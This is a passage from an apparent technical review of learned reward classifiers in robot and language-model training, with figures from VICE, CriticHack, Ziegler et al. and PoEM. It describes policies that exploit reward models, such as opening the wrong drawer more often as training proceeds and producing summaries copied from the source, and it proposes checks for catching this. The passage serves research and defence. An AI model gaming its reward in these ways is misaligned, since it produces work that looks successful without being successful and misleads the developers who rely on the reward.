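The drawback is that VICE also labels the policy's real successes as bad. Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of success examples and visited states. Let $q(s)$ be how common a state is among the examples and $d(s)$ how common it is among the visited states. The classifier that fits these labels best gives

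$$p(s) = \frac{q(s)}{q(s) + d(s)} .$$

A false positive that resembles none of the examples has $q(s) = 0$, so its score falls to 0. The score of a real success also falls as the policy succeeds more often. If successes look just like the examples, they score about 0.95 when they make up 5% of visited states, 0.67 at 50%, and 0.5 at 100%. With a reward threshold of 0.85, real successes would earn no reward once they made up more than 18% of visited states. A reward of $\ln p(s)$ works better, since successes still score higher than other states. The original VICE also includes the policy's action probabilities in the classifier's formula, which in theory recovers the correct probabilities once training has converged.

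A good state that is missing from the examples is a more serious problem. If every example shows a white cup, a state with a blue cup on the shelf has $q(s) = 0$, just as a false positive does, so VICE will train the classifier to reject it. VICE therefore needs many examples, usually around 50,000 when the states were images, according to Singh and colleagues.

*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* found that missing successes at random does little harm, even when it happens very often. VICE's misses can do more harm because they fall mostly on the kinds of success that its examples don't include.

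*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes how a classifier that has to tell an agent's successes from an expert's can score those successes as low as failures. As the agent approaches perfection, the only remaining differences are irrelevant details, which might include the lighting during the demonstrations, so the classifier has to rely on them.

A classifier trained this way can also give too little guidance at the start. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) shows this in a maze where the agent's starting point and the goal are in opposite corners. The classifier easily separates visited states from goal states, so it can score everything near the agent close to 0. Standard ways of smoothing its output created misleading peaks instead.

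Their remedy is to train two classifiers for each state they score, one with the state added as a good example and one with it added as a bad example. If the first gives "good" a probability of $p_1$ and the second gives "bad" a probability of $p_0$, the reward is $p_1/(p_1+p_0)$. A state unlike any other gets 0.5, because each classifier can fit the label it was given. If the agent has already visited such a state $n$ times, the first classifier has one good example of it and $n$ bad ones, so it gives $1/(n+1)$, while the second gives 1. The reward is then $1/(n+2)$, which is 0.1 after eight visits and 0.01 after 98. This encourages exploration, but it is safe only while the classifiers keep updating. If somebody froze them, an agent could collect 0.5 indefinitely in any such state it had not visited before the freeze.

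Another way to protect real successes is to leave the highest-scoring visited states out of the bad examples, as *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018) proposes. But those states also include the worst false positives, and the paper acknowledges that leaving out too many can remove the most informative examples.

### Asking a person about the highest-scoring states

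In the method of Singh and colleagues, the robot stops at fixed intervals and shows a person the state that the classifier has scored highest since the last question. The person says whether the state is a real success, and the classifier is retrained with that answer. Asking about the states the classifier was most uncertain about worked less well, because the aim was to remove false positives, and the policy is trained to reach high-scoring states.

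They also combined these questions with VICE. VICE has already labelled the state bad, so a "no" adds nothing. A "yes" adds the state to the success examples, which partly corrects VICE's mistake of labelling real successes bad.

Each task started with 80 pictures of success. The table gives the success rates of the trained robots over 10 trials:

| Task | Questions | Practice | Classifier trained once | VICE | Questions | VICE and questions |
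|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The questions covered at most 0.4% of the states the robot visited. The gap between success rates of 0% and 100% is far too large to be due to chance in 10 trials. A second training run might have gone differently, but combining VICE with questions also worked better in simulated versions of similar tasks, with five runs per method. The combination opened a simulated door in nearly every attempt, while VICE alone and questions alone each failed in some runs.

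Human labels of the highest-scoring states can't replace a random test sample. If a robot usually succeeds, most of those states could be real successes even if 10% of the attempts it gets rewarded for are failures.

### Early experience with language models

In one of the first experiments to train language models on human preferences, OpenAI researchers collected labels during training (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). Labellers chose the best of four texts, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning. Throughout training, labellers also compared the current policy's texts with the original model's. The researchers first used these comparisons to measure the policy's progress and then added them to the training data, as in the last step of the loop above.

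For comparison, they trained another policy on the same number of labels (60,000), all for texts from the original model. Labellers preferred summaries 64% of the time for Reddit posts (71% in the paper's introduction) and 65% of the time for news articles when they came from the policy whose labels were collected during training. On two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a happy or a descriptive style, it made no difference when the labels were collected.

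The results for summaries favour collecting labels during training, but they come from single training runs, which can vary a lot. On Reddit posts, for example, a policy trained with 60,000 labels lost to one trained with 30,000 in 60% of comparisons.

The labellers also rewarded copying, which the researchers had not intended. The trained policy's summaries consisted almost entirely of sentences copied from the source, and labellers preferred them to human-written summaries 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Because training depended on a constant supply of new labels, the researchers often discovered poor labelling only after a run had finished.

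They concluded that labels should come in batches, with the reward model frozen while the policy trains. This is easier to debug and leaves time to check the labels.

### More successes and more wrong drawers

A rising success rate can hide a failure that training is making more common. In *CriticHack*, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. It started with a policy that succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. Training then changed these rates by the following numbers of percentage points:

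| Reward used for training | Change in successes | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True reward from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last increase, 1.6 points, is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also ran some of these policies on a physical robot, with 120 trials for each condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the true reward. Success rates rose after both kinds of training. The researchers used the same starting policy and training algorithm each time and repeated every training run at least three times, so the results are strong evidence that the learned rewards caused the extra failures. This evidence covers only one task, although a second task, stacking cubes, gave similar results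 in one arrangement of the cubes.

An ordinary accuracy test would have given no warning. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer separated successes from failures with a ROC-AUC of 0.85. But only about 17% of the failures involved the wrong drawer, and Robometer could hardly tell those from successes (0.54). It separated the other failures much better (about 0.91), and the overall figure is the weighted average:

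$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85 .$$

In the loop described above, people labelling only accepted attempts would have found bad ones in the first handful. In a related experiment on the same task, Robometer's rule for ending an attempt as a success accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of real successes. Labellers should also note how each bad attempt failed, such as "opened the wrong drawer", because the developer needs more than the label "bad" to know what to fix.

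When the policy trains in simulation, the reward can be repaired without labels. After each attempt, the simulator moves every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, and Robometer scores the altered images, so opening the upper drawer earns no reward. With this reward, successes rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as with the true reward.

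### Training a new policy from scratch

A reward model can work well for the policy it was trained with but fail when used to train a new one. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues showed this in simple simulated environments in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They trained an agent and a reward model together, then froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent from a random start. A program compared clips using the true reward, so human mistakes can't explain the results.

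In a running task, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of labelling. The longer it practised, the better it ran, and the worse the new agents did. They suggest that with long practice nearly all the labelled clips showed good running, so the reward model learned little about the transition from bad running to good, which every new agent has to go through.

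In another environment, the agent earned reward for staying in one of two connected rooms. The original agent rarely left that room, so the reward model had few labels for the other room and sometimes wrongly gave high rewards there. Some new agents did better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agent did about equally well with or without averaging, so its performance did not reveal the problem.

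These environments are much simpler than a robot's workspace, where averaging networks may not help as much. Still, the experiments suggest changing the loop so that the developer keeps the labels from every round, including those of clumsy early attempts. They also suggest that the test attempts in the last round should come from a policy trained from scratch, and preferably from several such policies.

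Training each extra policy on a real robot can take hours, so this test makes sense mainly if the classifier will also train other robots or later policies. A developer who needs only the policy already trained can test that policy and discard the classifier. Reuse is especially doubtful for a classifier retrained with VICE, because its scores depend on which states its own policy visited.

### Measuring agreement during training

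A reward model doesn't always become less reliable as its policy improves. In *GroundedDream*, where policies train inside a learned simulator that generates video, the frozen classifier correctly classified 468 of 500 attempts from an ordinary simulator. It labeled 24 of 224 failures (11%) as successes.

The researchers tested the rewards again while a policy was training. At the start and after 25 and 50 rounds, they took 512 attempts from the learned simulator, replayed the actions in the ordinary simulator, and compared the reward with the actual outcome. The average of the F1 scores for successes and failures was 70% at the start, 73% after 25 rounds and 86% after 50.

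On the 500 ordinary videos, the same measure would be about 94%, so most of the initial disagreement probably came from the generated videos, which could show a grasp that would have failed in the ordinary simulator. The test showed no sign that the policy was increasingly exploiting the reward, but it covered only one task and one training run. The attempts may also have become easier to judge as the policy improved.

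This check needs no human labels because the ordinary simulator reports the outcome. On real robots, even a perfect score on the 15 test attempts would have left an error rate of up to 18% possible. The researchers ran the final policies on the robots and counted completed tasks over 600 trials, covering three policies and four tasks. Success rose from 31% before reinforcement learning to 51% after.

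Counting completed tasks is the right way to judge a final policy. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2022) show in *Do We Use the Right Measure?* that the usual measures of learned rewards do not always indicate how well a robot behaves.

### Predicting the result before training

*CriticHack* proposes a simple check for predicting what a reward will do before developers train on it, which would save them a lot of time. The developer records attempts by the untrained policy, sorts them by outcome, and compares the outcomes' average scores. Mild training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher on average than the attempts it can replace. In the drawer task, Robometer's scores averaged 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, so the check predicts more wrong-drawer failures.

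The check was right in all nine cases, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training. In the stacking task, it correctly identified the one arrangement of cubes in which training would increase wrong-object stacks. These rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to 0% in two others. The check took 120 to 512 labelled attempts, about 2% to 10% of the 5,040 attempts in one training run.

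However, someone has to suspect that the policy might open the wrong drawer before they can sort attempts by that error. The untrained policy also has to make the error sometimes, because an error that the policy discovers only during training would not appear in the sample.

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, go further and predict the trained policy itself. They start with several language models that grew out of the same reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by training on different rewards. PoEM scores a small set of replies with the new reward. It then looks for weights $\alpha_k$ that predict these scores from how much each trained model $\pi_k$ has raised or lowered the probability of each reply. The predicted policy is

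$$\log \pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \sum_k \alpha_k \big[\log \pi_k(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

People could read and label replies from this policy before anyone trains on the new reward. PoEM also calculates how well the existing models account for the new reward's scores. Of the 23 predictions with a high value on this measure, 3 clearly failed, compared with 15 of the other 27.

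This is useful for choosing between rewards but weak protection against reward hacking. Hamidieh and colleagues have not tested whether PoEM predicts unintended effects, and they warn that a policy may exploit rare replies that the scored set doesn't contain. Such replies would not affect the weights, so the prediction could look good but miss them. For now, a developer would still have to label what the trained policy does.

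### What the loop costs

Labelling a robot's attempts takes less time than retraining its policy. Ninety ten-second attempts take 15 minutes to record and about as long to watch. If each policy needs one to two and a half hours of practice, as most of HIL-SERL's did, five rounds of retraining take between 5 and 12.5 hours. A chatbot may need a much stricter limit. To show that fewer than 0.1% of its accepted replies are bad, with the same allowance for five rounds, people would have to label about 4,600 replies per round.

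The loop can also be dangerous, because a policy has to reach a bad state before anyone can label it. That may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a bent pin on a memory card, but not if a car could drive off a cliff. Developers can run the first rounds in simulation, ask people about invented states as ReQueST does, or have a person block dangerous actions. They can also keep the first rounds short. In *CriticHack*, wrong-object failures grew steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point, so an early sample could have shown the trend before it became large. None of these precautions reliably protects against a danger that appears only late in training on the real machine.

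The loop can also make the labellers' own mistakes worse. Each round removes only the false positives that people recognise. If the labellers and the classifier both mistake a bad state for a good one, it becomes a success example, and the next policy is trained even more strongly to reach it. The copied summaries and the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object would pass every round this way.

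The best protection is to check part of every sample against the actual outcome, for example by switching on the computer after ten accepted attempts in each round. If the computer often fails to detect the memory card, the developer should change the camera or the labelling guide before running another round.
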